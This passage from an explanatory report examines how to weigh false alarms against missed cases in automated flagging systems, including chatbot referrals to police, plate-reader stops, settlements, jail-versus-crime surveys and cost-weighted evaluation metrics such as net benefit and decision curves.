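Suppose the company has a third option besides an armed visit and doing nothing. A trained crisis worker phones first and sends the police only if the call is worrying. The call does 0.02 units of harm to a harmless person, and it leads to a police visit for 1% of harmless people and 80% of planners. On average, each harmless person then bears 0.03 units of harm instead of 1, and calling a planner prevents 160 units instead of 200. A call prevents more harm than it causes when the chance that the person is a planner exceeds about 0.02%, a threshold low enough to include the violent talkers.

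The best plan is to send the police straight to the 200 users with specific plans and call everyone else in the table.

| Policy | Planners visited | Harmless people visited | Harmless people called | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for armed visits | 50 | 3,150 | 0 | 6,850 |
| Visit specific plans, call the rest | 68 | about 510 | 32,940 | about 12,400 |

With the call, police reach more planners and visit about a sixth as many harmless people. No threshold for armed visits could do both.

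The result depends on how well calls work. A call might alert a planner, who could lie or attack sooner. For users with vague plans, calling beats an immediate visit only if the call identifies more than about 52% of the planners. A call about a private conversation is also an intrusion. If that intrusion did 0.2 units of harm instead of 0.02, the company should stop calling the violent talkers but still call the users with vague plans.

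Schools have much less time, but a check needn't delay the police. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, and a dispatcher could have phoned the safety office while the cars were on their way. The call would have helped only if someone answered, and the principal had already tried to reach the safety staff.

OpenAI has its own measures short of contacting the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT is to answer more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats, and OpenAI is working on ending conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. The company also directs people in distress to helplines. These measures burden harmless users little, but unlike a phone call, they don't help anyone find out whether the person is dangerous. A ban doesn't either, and the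 Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the shooter's name.

Once OpenAI makes a referral, the police decide whether to phone or send armed officers. The company can still influence that choice by including its reviewers' doubts and a way to withdraw the referral, so that officers don't receive a tentative judgement as a report of an armed man.

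### Referring more and referring less

The old rule looks too strict if staff took "credible and imminent" to mean more likely than not. A 50% threshold implies that failing to refer a future killer is no worse than sending the police to a harmless person. Few people would defend treating those errors as equal, even though a police visit wouldn't stop every attack. Police can also look up facts that a chatbot company can't see, such as earlier complaints or whether the user owns a gun, so a referral can be worthwhile even when the conversation alone is weak evidence.

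One argument against referring more accounts to police is that the case for doing so relies on hindsight. One banned account is now well known, but OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts it banned in 2025 whose owners never hurt anyone. In the invented example, a referral is worthwhile if at least one in about 200 such users is planning an attack. If the real figure is one in 10,000, armed visits would do far more harm than good. According to Edelson, OpenAI also said that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. The Kenwood students' account supports that, and Allen is now in therapy. People who fear a visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, which would leave the company with fewer warnings and fewer chances to suggest a helpline.

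How companies weigh the two errors depends largely on which ones they are sued for. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that it should have warned the police, a duty that no court has yet applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If courts penalize companies only for the attacks they fail to report, companies will have reason to report almost anyone, and police will visit many more harmless people. Omnilert has been sued over both errors, by the students at Kenwood and by the survivor in Nashville, so it has a financial reason to weigh one against the other.

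## Settlements, surveys and compensation laws as measures of harm

The severity figures used so far were invented, and an agency that wants to weight its errors needs real ones. One source is settlements from lawsuits over wrong flags, which often end in a payment. That payment is the closest thing to a price for being held at gunpoint by mistake. Researchers have also surveyed people about how bad jail is, and legislatures have set compensation for each year of wrongful imprisonment.

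### What cities have paid

The largest payment in the table below went to the family in Aurora, Colorado. Police stopped their car because a stolen motorcycle in Montana had the same plate number. Officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes and removed the girls' handcuffs after about eight and a half (Slevin, 2024, *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police*).

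The smallest payments went to Isoke Robinson in Detroit and Brandon Upchurch, the Toledo driver whom a police dog attacked. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Wouldn’t Stop Crying’* reports that Detroit police were looking for a white Dodge Charger after a drive-by shooting in 2023. They had no plate number and picked Robinson's car from plate reader records, then kept it for three weeks with her driving licence and work badge inside. Da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* puts Upchurch's payment at $35,000.

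The table includes Christiana Porter and Jadarrius Rose for comparison because their cases involved similar force but no faulty alert. Mission Local (2026) reported Porter's settlement while it still awaited approval by San Francisco's supervisors, and the Associated Press (2024) reported Rose's.

| Who and where | What happened | Time held | Force | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of five, Aurora | Police thought their car was stolen | Girls handcuffed for up to about 8.5 minutes | Guns drawn, handcuffs | $1.9 million |
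| Christiana Porter, San Francisco | Stop for jaywalking | Street stop | Officer slammed her against a wall | $825,000 |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Arrest after a false face match | About 30 hours | Arrest | $300,000 |
| Jadarrius Rose, Circleville, Ohio | Truck driver whom police pursued | Roadside arrest | Police dog bit him | $225,000 |
| Brandon Upchurch, Toledo, Ohio | Camera misread his plate | Several hours in jail | Guns drawn, police dog bit him | $35,000 |
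| Isoke Robinson, Detroit | Her car resembled a suspect's | During a search; car held three weeks | Guns drawn, handcuffs | $35,000 |

The highest sum, paid in Aurora, is about 54 times the lowest, paid to Upchurch, partly because the Aurora payment covered five people. If they shared it equally, each received $380,000, which is still 11 times what Upchurch got.

The order in the table doesn't match the severity of the injuries either. The Aurora family suffered lasting distress, but they weren't jailed or bitten by a dog, as Upchurch was. Da Costa reports that Upchurch then lost his lawn care and forklift jobs, sold his truck and was evicted. An evaluator who took severity weights directly from the table would rate his experience a tenth as bad as theirs.

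### Why the sums don't follow the injury

A city that settles is buying its way out of a trial, so it will pay roughly what it expects to lose:

settlement ≈ chance that the plaintiff wins × likely award + legal costs saved

Suppose a jury would award $500,000 for an injury. Ignoring legal costs, the case is worth $350,000 if the plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning and $35,000 if the chance is 7%, even though the injury is the same.

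A victim's chance of winning a claim depends heavily on legal rules about fault. Qualified immunity can protect an officer however badly the victim was hurt, and a reasonable mistake can make a stop lawful. The San Diego Reader describes a case in which officers got a plate check wrong and suspected that a car was stolen. The judge held that the mistake had created reasonable suspicion, and that the officers broke the law only by continuing to detain the occupants after finding their error. A false alert may therefore weaken the victim's claim by giving the officer an excuse, even though the occupants would have been just as frightened during the lawful part of the stop.

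Five years after the stop, Denise Green had won only the right to put her claims to a jury. *San Francisco - Paying the Price for Surveillance Without Safeguards* (Cagle, 2014) cites the cost of the suit as a warning to other cities. Someone with less time or money, or a less determined lawyer, might have given up or settled for a small sum.

Video raises both the chance of winning and the likely award. In Aurora, some of the dozen or so bystanders filmed the girls face down on the ground, and the footage caused outrage in the year that police killed George Floyd. Rose and Upchurch are a closer comparison, since police dogs bit both men in Ohio within a year of each other. Video of the attack on Rose drew national attention, and he received more than six times as much as Upchurch. The two cases differ in other ways, so the video may not explain the whole gap.

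Lawyers also bargain for things other than money. The ACLU and a University of Michigan law school project backed Williams, and his settlement included Detroit's new limits on face recognition, so the $300,000 is only part of what the city gave up. Robinson needed a lawyer just to get her car back. Settlements also depend on local juries, because a city's lawyers will offer more where jurors tend to distrust the police.

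Most wrongful stops probably never lead to a payment. The Institute for Justice has listed far more plate reader cases than there are settlements on the public record. Da Costa mentions a $45,000 settlement in California and others whose amounts are confidential. If one victim in 20 received $35,000, a city would pay an average of $1,750 per wrongful stop. A department that used its own legal costs as the severity weight would count the harm to the other 19 victims as zero.

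Settlements can give a rough lower bound on the harm when the city was clearly at fault and had every reason to pay as little as possible, but they are a poor guide to how much worse one harm is than another.

### Who pays

In Aurora, Detroit and Circleville, the city paid. The money usually comes from residents, though insurance sometimes covers part of it. According to the Police Funding Database, Chicago's insurance covered $5 million of a $25 million settlement with two men, Hood and Washington, who had sued over alleged fabricated evidence and coerced testimony. Chicago approved $220 million in police settlements between January 2021 and September 2023.

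The vendor seldom pays, though it may have chosen the camera, the software and the default threshold. Even if it did pay, the amount might have little effect on its finances. Da Costa puts Flock's annual revenue at around $500 million, or $35,000 in less than 40 minutes.

Officers rarely face serious consequences for these errors. Prosecutors in Aurora found no crime, partly because the officers had followed their training for high-risk stops, and one officer served a 160-hour suspension. In Toledo, police wanted a tan Chevrolet Malibu, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*, but Upchurch was driving a red Dodge pickup. WTOL reported that the police chief reprimanded the officer for failing to check the plate by eye, but found that releasing the dog was within policy. The department therefore did not punish the decision that made the error so harmful.

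### Comparing jail with being a crime victim

Surveys ask people about harm directly instead of relying on courts. The best known for this purpose is in Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), which examines how dangerous an arrested person must be before jailing them until trial prevents more harm than it causes.

They avoided dollar values, because a rich person will offer more than a poor one to escape the same harm. Their online survey had respondents compare two bad experiences, and Stevenson describes the steps in University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast:

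1. Respondents listed what would be hard about being in jail, and what would be hard about being the victim of a crime.
2. They chose between the two, for example between a month in jail and a burglary. If they chose jail, the next question offered a longer stay, such as a year.
3. After a few such choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

The questions covered burglary, robbery and serious assault. Respondents imagined both the crime and the time in jail happening to themselves, because the researchers expected people to care less about a stranger in jail, who they would assume had done something wrong.

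The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson write that nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third said the same of being a crime victim. Both groups' medians were almost the same as the whole sample's.

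A detention threshold follows from these equivalences. Let J be the harm of the jail term and H the harm of the crime. Jailing someone prevents p × H of expected harm and inflicts J for certain, since jail is just as bad for a person who would have committed the crime. Detention is therefore worthwhile only if

p ≥ J / H

This agrees with the earlier threshold formula, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). Jailing a harmless person costs J, and releasing a dangerous one costs H − J more than jailing them, so the threshold is J / (J + H − J), or J / H.

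If the jail term is a month and the crime is a serious assault, the harm of jail (J) equals the harm of the crime (H), so the court would have to be certain that the person would commit the assault if released. Shorter detention isn't much easier to justify. If the harm of jail grows evenly with time, each day does a thirtieth as much harm as an assault, so each day must prevent at least a 1 in 30 chance of an assault. Stevenson and Mayson give the example of a person with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks, which just meets this threshold.

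Real forecasts fall far short of that. In a validation study of one widely used risk tool, people in the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such offence. By the median answer, jailing them would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

Stevenson and Mayson conclude that pretrial detention to prevent crime is almost never justified by its own stated logic. That conclusion depends on which crimes are counted, and they left out murder, rape and domestic violence. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, a short summary with the same title as their article, quotes their reason for excluding murder, which is that nearly everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered.

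The Philadelphia murder forecast shows how much the omission matters. About 6.4% of the people it flagged were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, or roughly 0.27% a month. Jailing all of them for one month would prevent as much harm as it caused if each crime were as bad as about 375 months (31 years) in jail. Most people would call a murder worse than that. But the forecast also counted attempted murders, some of which may have left nobody badly hurt, and jail might only have delayed some of the attacks. The survey is therefore a strong argument against jailing people to prevent burglaries, but a much weaker one against jailing them to prevent deaths.

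Other researchers have found a similar aversion to being locked up. Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed the same method to test whether prison sentences are proportionate to the harm of the crime. Women in their survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender. *Choosing Freedom*, which all four researchers wrote for Inquest, concedes that people may be bad at imagining an experience they haven't had, and that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbours.

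### What renters would pay to avoid police force

Another survey used rents to put a dollar value on crime and police violence. Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Policing*, recruited 1,035 American renters online and asked each of them twelve times to choose among five hypothetical homes. The homes differed in rent, size, school quality, violent crime and police use of force.

On average, renters would pay $9 more a month to live somewhere with one fewer violent crime a year per 10,000 residents, and $35 more for one fewer use of force. The paper converts the first figure into a price per crime. A household's $9 a month is $108 a year, and 10,000 residents make up about 4,348 households, so together they would pay about $470,000 to prevent one violent crime. The same arithmetic gives about $1.8 million for one use of force, close to the Aurora settlement.

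The ratio of about four violent crimes to one use of force changed little when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population. A group of 66 students, who received real housing recommendations based on their answers, gave force even more weight. But 19% of the respondents in a follow-up said they avoided police force only because they took it as a sign of something else about a neighbourhood.

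The results of the two surveys can't be combined directly. If a month in jail is as bad as one serious assault, and a use of force is as bad as four violent crimes, then a use of force is as bad as about four months in jail. Few people would choose four months in jail over a few minutes at gunpoint. The renters' figure is broader because it includes the fear of everyone who lives nearby, and the uses of force they had in mind included shootings. "Violent crime" in their survey also ranged from assault and battery to murder.

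A police department would do better to ask people a question like Stevenson and Mayson's, such as how many days in jail would be as bad as being held at gunpoint with their children. According to Inquest, researchers have already used the method for police stops, arrests and false accusations, and it is cheap to run online. Even a rough answer could settle the earlier choice between checking every plate and restricting when officers draw guns.

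### What the law pays for wrongful imprisonment

Legislatures have also set compensation amounts, mostly for people who were wrongly convicted. US federal law allows up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or about $137 a day, and up to $100,000 for each year on death row, or about $274 a day. Texas pays $80,000 a year, or about $219 a day, plus an annuity.

The federal law contains an explicit severity weight, since Congress set compensation for a day awaiting execution at twice the rate for any other day in prison. Within each category, every day is compensated equally, which makes little sense for short detentions, where someone can lose a job in the first week and a home in the second month.

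These laws also cover a narrow group. The federal and Texas schemes require a conviction, so neither would compensate someone like Angela Lipps, whose charges prosecutors dropped. At the federal rate, her time in jail would come to a little over $20,000.

A legislature setting compensation for wrongful imprisonment has a budget to protect and doesn't base the sum on how bad prison is. It also offers the money without requiring proof that any official did wrong, which a lawsuit usually requires. The sums are more consistent than settlements because everyone gets the same rate, but that rate is probably far too low to measure the harm.

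### One month in jail, priced three ways

Settlements for short detentions can't be scaled up to a month, because much of the money is for the arrest itself. The Chicago case is a better comparison. Hood received $17.5 million for 22 years in prison, or about $2,180 a day, and Washington received $7.5 million for 12 years, or about $1,710 a day.

The survey answer requires a dollar value for a serious assault. The table uses the renters' $470,000 for an average violent crime and a lower estimate of about $150,000, cited by Holz and colleagues. The lower estimate adds up observed costs such as lost property and awards to victims.

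| Source | Implied price of 30 days |
|---|---|
| US federal law, ordinary imprisonment | $4,100 |
| Texas law, before the annuity | $6,600 |
| Chicago settlement | $51,000 to $65,000 |
| Jail survey, with the lower price for a violent crime | $150,000 |
| Jail survey, with the renters' price | $470,000 |

The highest price is more than 100 times the lowest. Stevenson and Mayson would object to the last two rows, since they designed their survey to avoid dollar values, and a serious assault may be more or less harmful than the average violent crime. But the statutory amounts are so far below the others that no reasonable adjustment closes the gap.

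The source used for the cost of wrongly jailing someone can decide the threshold for detention. Suppose that releasing a dangerous person does $100,000 more harm than holding that person for a month. If the court uses the federal price, it should detain anyone with more than about a 4% chance of being dangerous. If it uses the renters' price, the chance has to be above 82%. An agency could justify either policy by picking the source it liked, so it should publish its choice and show the threshold that each of the other sources gives.

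### Whether liberty should have a price

Some people reject such trade-offs altogether. Stevenson and Mayson begin by asking how many people the state should be willing to lock up to prevent one crime, and they acknowledge that many thoughtful readers will answer "None!" On this view, a person who has done nothing wrong has a right not to be jailed for someone else's benefit, and no amount of benefit can outweigh that right. The median respondent's willingness to accept some trade doesn't answer this objection, because a person may choose a day in jail over a burglary for themselves without having agreed that a court may make that choice for them.

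A price can also change how officials behave. A city that expects to pay $35,000 for a dog attack may budget for attacks instead of trying to prevent them. Dollar prices tend to value people unequally, too. Holz and colleagues found that the sums renters would pay varied with race and income, so a department that used such sums neighbourhood by neighbourhood could give less weight to force against poor residents.

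The usual reply is that governments already trade liberty against safety. American law permits detention before trial, in immigration cases and for quarantine without requiring that the detained person deserve it. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed pretrial detention where the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. That comparison requires some view of how much each interest matters. Yet Stevenson and Mayson know of no statute or court that has specified what probability of harm, over what period, is enough to justify detention.

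Any risk threshold for jailing people implies a comparison between the harm of jail and the harm of crime, even if no one states it. A judge who jails someone from the 2.5% risk group for a month, to prevent a violent crime, is acting as if that crime were as bad as 40 months in jail. Few judges would endorse that comparison in writing. Mayson warns that leaving the reasoning vague can "cloak other, and uglier, forces", such as the belief that the people in jail matter less.

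This reply shows that the trade is common, which doesn't make it right. Someone can consistently hold that the state should never jail a person to prevent a future crime, and accept that some preventable crimes will happen. But most of the decisions in earlier sections are different. Police have to respond somehow to a stolen-car alert, and a benefit office has to decide whether to ask before it stops a payment. Any choice will burden some innocent people, and refusing to compare the burdens leaves the choice to habit or convenience.

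Fixed limits and weights can also work together. Detroit's ban on arrests based solely on a face match applies no matter how serious the crime or how favourable the ratio. Weights are useful for choosing among the options these limits leave open, such as how quickly to send officers, whether to phone first and where to set a camera's threshold. For those choices an agency needs only ratios between harms, not dollar values. The renters' ratio of four violent crimes to one use of force didn't vary with race or income, though the sums they would pay did.

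The argument for giving less weight to harm to the flagged person is also weakest for false positives. Stevenson and Mayson find it hard to dismiss one reason for doing so, that an arrested person may be partly to blame for the danger. A driver whose plate a camera misread bears no such blame. Whoever sets the severity of a wrong flag should count a minute at gunpoint as they would if the driver were in their own family.

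## Evaluation methods that weight errors by their consequences

An agency that has decided how bad one harm is compared with another can build that ratio into its tests of an AI system. Medical researchers have done this since 2006 with a score called net benefit, which rises with each real case the system flags and falls with each false flag. The more harmful a false flag is, the more it lowers the score.

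### Net benefit

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false ones, n the number of people the system checks and t the threshold. By the threshold formula, t/(1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, which is how bad a false flag is relative to a miss. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets a quarter of the benefit of finding one cancer.

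*Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the formula to an 1884 publication by Peirce. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with a wine importer who buys in euros, sells in dollars and needs an exchange rate to calculate the profit. Correct flags are the income, false flags are the expense, and t/(1 − t) is the exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven real cases in every 100 people with no false flags.

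Suppose two models check the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 are real cases. Model A finds 80 of the real cases and wrongly flags 100 other people. Model B finds 60 and wrongly flags 20.

| Threshold | A false flag cancels | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 of a real case | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 real case | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 real cases | −0.82 | −0.12 | −8 |

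Model A is the better choice at a threshold of 0.1 and model B at 0.5. Model A finds 20 more cases than B but also raises 80 more false flags, so it is better only if a false flag is less than a quarter as bad as a miss, which corresponds to a threshold below 0.2. Flagging nobody scores zero at every threshold. Both models score below zero at 0.9, so an agency with that threshold should use neither.

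*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that the rule for yes-or-no flags carries over: net benefit is above zero exactly when precision is above the threshold. Model A's precision is 80/180, or 44%, and model B's is 60/80, or 75%. An agency that needs to be more than 75% sure before acting should not act on either model's flags. A system beats flagging everyone if the share of real cases among the people it leaves alone is below the threshold. Model A leaves 820 people alone, and 20 of them, or 2.4%, are real cases. An agency should therefore flag everyone if its threshold is below 2.4%, use A from 2.4% to 20%, use B from 20% to 75%, and flag nobody above 75%.

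The same rule applies to the cases in earlier sections. Michigan's fully automated fraud findings had a precision of 7%, so they were worth acting on only if wrongly accusing someone of fraud was less than a thirteenth as bad as missing a real fraud. In Los Angeles, about a third of the resolved alerts were wrong, so acting on them was worthwhile if responding to a wrong alert was less than about twice as bad as ignoring a right one, which depends heavily on whether the officers drew their guns.

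### Decision curves

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody. It is useful when people disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical group of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer. They stop the plot at 20% because they think it unreasonable for a patient or doctor to require a higher risk before a biopsy. A model that combines several markers has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where giving every man a biopsy is slightly better. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

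The usual measures of accuracy don't show the consequences of errors. The most common one in medicine is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would then hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on statistical tests for net benefit, describes a real choice between two prostate models that a doctor couldn't make from AUC and calibration alone, because the model with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) had somewhat miscalibrated probabilities.

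Vickers and colleagues say that people should choose the range of thresholds by considering the harms, and only then check how the model performs in that range. People sometimes do the reverse, finding the range where the curves show a model doing well and adopting a threshold from it. A police force that did this could justify almost any response to an alert, because it would be setting the value of a wrongful stop to suit its software.

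Researchers disagree about how much statistical uncertainty matters. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone choosing between two bus routes home should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. Hoessly's advice seems better for a public agency, because the agency can usually keep its old procedure and test for longer instead of choosing a model right away. Model B produced 20 false flags in one test, and a second test of the same size could easily produce 12 or 30.

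Decision curves are common in medical journals but less so in machine learning. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models that predict the risks of heart surgery, found that few studies in its field included decision curves. In one large comparison that did, the models had a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### Scores for a threshold known only within a range

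In the survey by Flores and colleagues, 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. The researchers used a language model to summarize the papers and checked only a handful of its answers by hand. The list of metric names the model could use left out net benefit, so the survey can't be used to count the papers that reported it.

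Accuracy always ranks systems in the same order as net benefit at a threshold of 0.5. Model A is 88% accurate and model B is 94% accurate, so judging by accuracy alone would favor B for everyone, including users who should choose A. AUC has a less obvious flaw. It can be read as an average over many cost ratios, but the model's own scores determine the weight each ratio gets, and those scores contain no information about harm.

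Flores and colleagues sort evaluations by two questions. The first is whether each decision stands alone, like a traffic stop, or competes with others for a fixed number of places, such as 50 places on a supervision programme. For the supervision programme, the share of correct flags among the top 50 is a reasonable measure. The second question is whether the evaluator knows the decision threshold exactly. They think most real systems make separate decisions at an uncertain threshold, and that researchers seldom use the measures suited to this.

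Those measures average a quantity called regret. At a threshold t,

regret = t × false flags per person + (1 − t) × misses per person

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Apart from a constant factor, it equals regret averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. Critics objected in 2017 that this includes thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues answer with a bounded version that averages only over a plausible range, from a to b:

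1. Raise every prediction below a to a, and lower every prediction above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score.
3. Subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment.
4. Divide by the width of the range, b − a.

The range of thresholds used for averaging can change which model scores better. At threshold t, model A's regret is 0.02 + 0.08t and model B's is 0.04 − 0.02t, where lower is better. Averaged over all thresholds, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.03, so B is better. If the agency is confident that its threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.25, it can average over that range instead. A then scores 0.032 and B scores 0.037, so A is better.

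Flores and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real data on breast cancer risk. Published risk thresholds for preventive treatment include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The study compared four models, including one adjusted to perform well around 2%. Across all thresholds, the adjusted model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a bounded score about 18% lower than the others'.

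The method assumes that the predictions are real probabilities and that a miss is equally bad at every cost ratio in the range. It also works best when the range is narrow. In the previous section, different prices for a month in jail gave thresholds from 4% to 82%. Over that range the bounded score favours model B, although model A is better at the lowest price. When disagreement is that wide, the full curve represents it better than an average does.

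### Weighting the errors in a test

Several experiments published in 2026 show what changes when researchers weight errors. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave each test example its own cost. One of their datasets contains 1.8 million online comments that several people had each labelled as toxic or not. The cost of misjudging a comment was the size of

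log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

A mistake on a comment with a 10–0 vote has a weight of 2.40, about seven times the 0.34 for a comment with a 6–4 vote. The weighted error is the total weight of the comments the model gets wrong divided by the total weight of all comments.

| Task | Ordinary error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in barn photographs | 6.7% | 4.2% |
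| High blood pressure from health data | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 11.7% | 10.4% |

Most mistakes were on borderline examples. The rankings by ordinary and weighted error had a correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98, so weighting barely changed which methods did best.

These costs measure how clear an example is, not how much harm a mistake does. The photograph in the Gunnison alert was dark and blurry, and a panel might well have split over the misread character. The method would then have given the error a low cost, although it ended with a handgun pointed at a car carrying two teenagers. Scoring plate readers this way would lower the error figure by discounting some of the mistakes that matter most. Kang and Mussmann say that where real costs exist, they can replace the votes, and warn that assigning low costs to ambiguous cases could excuse poor performance on marginalized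 groups.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) use a weighting closer to real consequences in *Adapt or Calibrate?*. They tested five openly available models that answer questions about medical images, and asked how many answers a clinic could accept without review. The clinic accepts an answer if its confidence score is high enough, with the threshold set so that no more than 20% of accepted answers are wrong. In a supplementary analysis, they sorted 41 types of question into three tiers of harm weighted 1, 3 and 9, so a wrong diagnosis counts nine times as much as a wrong judgement about image quality.

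On one set of questions, mostly about scans and X-rays, the weights cut the share of the workload that the clinic could accept by roughly half. That share fell from 34.6% to 19.9% for the best of the five confidence methods and from 22.2% to 11.8% for the worst. Only one neighbouring pair of methods swapped places in the ranking. The weights would therefore have made little difference to a hospital choosing between methods, but a hospital planning how many doctors it needs for review would have had to take them into account.

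The drop occurred because the models were right on 79% of the low-harm questions in that set but only 43% of the high-harm ones. The clinic would mostly have been accepting answers to easy, low-harm questions. On another set, the models were right on 50% of the high-harm questions and 38% of the low-harm ones, and weighting raised the acceptable share slightly. Testing is therefore needed to find the size and even the direction of the change.

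The figures rely on harm tiers that a language model drafted and the researchers reviewed without a clinician. The shares are also upper limits, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues picked the bar using the same answers they scored. When they set the bar beforehand from a separate set of labelled questions, with a statistical guarantee and equal weights, the method that had reached 34.6% covered only 6.0%.

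### Training a system with the weights

Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of training a system to avoid serious errors, such as giving more weight to examples where an error would be serious or showing the model those examples more often. No method helped consistently on the real datasets, and the differences rarely exceeded 0.7 percentage points. Focal loss, which concentrates training on examples the model finds hard, pushed the weighted error above 80% at its stronger settings. It gives less weight to examples that people agree on, and errors on those examples are the serious ones here.

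Weighting did help on artificial data in which the inputs almost completely determined how serious an error would be. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting may only work under this condition. If they are right, it would do little for police software, because a photograph of a license plate doesn't show whether the nearest officers are from the Plymouth police, who stopped the car reviewer, or the Minneapolis police, who by their account would have drawn guns.

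Some apparent gains from weighted training come only from flagging more cases. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) trained models to warn when a simulated robot was going to get into trouble within about five seconds. Straying from the path had a weight of 1, a near miss 5 and a collision 25. The results below are for logistic regression, the simplest of the models.

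| Training | False positive rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| No severity weights | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| Weights for severity | 33.3% | 313 |
| Weights for severity, speed, nearby obstacles and unreliable sensors | 49.9% | 82 |

Most of the apparent improvement from the most elaborate weighting came from a lower threshold, which anyone can set without retraining. That weighting appears to cut the cost of misses by almost three-quarters compared with the simpler one. When Ferzana compared the two at the same false positive rate of about 33%, with thresholds fixed on separate data, the cost of misses was 306 for the elaborate weighting and 318 for the simpler one, a difference of 4%.

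The measure of harm from missed failures also leaves out false alarms. On each fifth of the data, the elaborate weighting reduced that harm by about 230 units but added about 1,000 false alarms. This trade is worthwhile only if a false alarm does less than 0.23 units of harm, about a quarter as much as straying from the path. Even that limit is too high, because Ferzana had removed about nine in ten of the harmless moments from the test. Including them all would raise the number of extra false alarms to about 9,000 and lower the limit to less than 0.03 units.

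In a harder simulation that included collisions, the elaborate version predicted 98.4% of collisions but also flagged 79.9% of harmless moments. The simpler version predicted 96.6% and flagged 41.3%, and Ferzana considers it more practical for most robots. Net benefit would have revealed the elaborate version's excess of false alarms, because it subtracts for false alarms as well as adding for correct ones.

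### Putting effort where mistakes are worst

Weighting was more useful when researchers used it to decide how much effort each task receives. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) rated the consequence of failing each of 300 software repair tasks from a public benchmark as 0, 1 or 2. A misleading log message scored 0 and silent corruption of data scored 2. They had enough budget to give a quarter of the tasks to strong systems and the rest to weak ones. To choose that quarter, they had a small language model predict from each task's description how bad a failure would be, before anyone had attempted a solution.

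| How the strong systems' tasks were picked | Weighted loss | Success on the most serious tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks, from past results | 268.25 | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| At random | 231.20 | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Hardest tasks, by prediction | 224.00 | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Worst consequences, by prediction | 209.75 | 51.1% | 18.4% |

The weighted loss adds up the consequence ratings of the failed tasks. He and colleagues report a 21.8% improvement over picking the hardest tasks from past results, but that baseline did worse than picking at random because even the strong systems failed most of those tasks. Compared with random picking, the loss fell by about 9%. The gain on the most serious tasks is still large, and a leaderboard of overall success would not have shown it, since the overall rates were nearly the same, at 18.4% and 18.0%.

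Part of the effect could have come from using different systems. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving selected tasks eight attempts and the rest one. The loss was 83 when they selected tasks by predicted consequence and about 92 when they selected them at random. This version counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, but someone without the benchmark's tests wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

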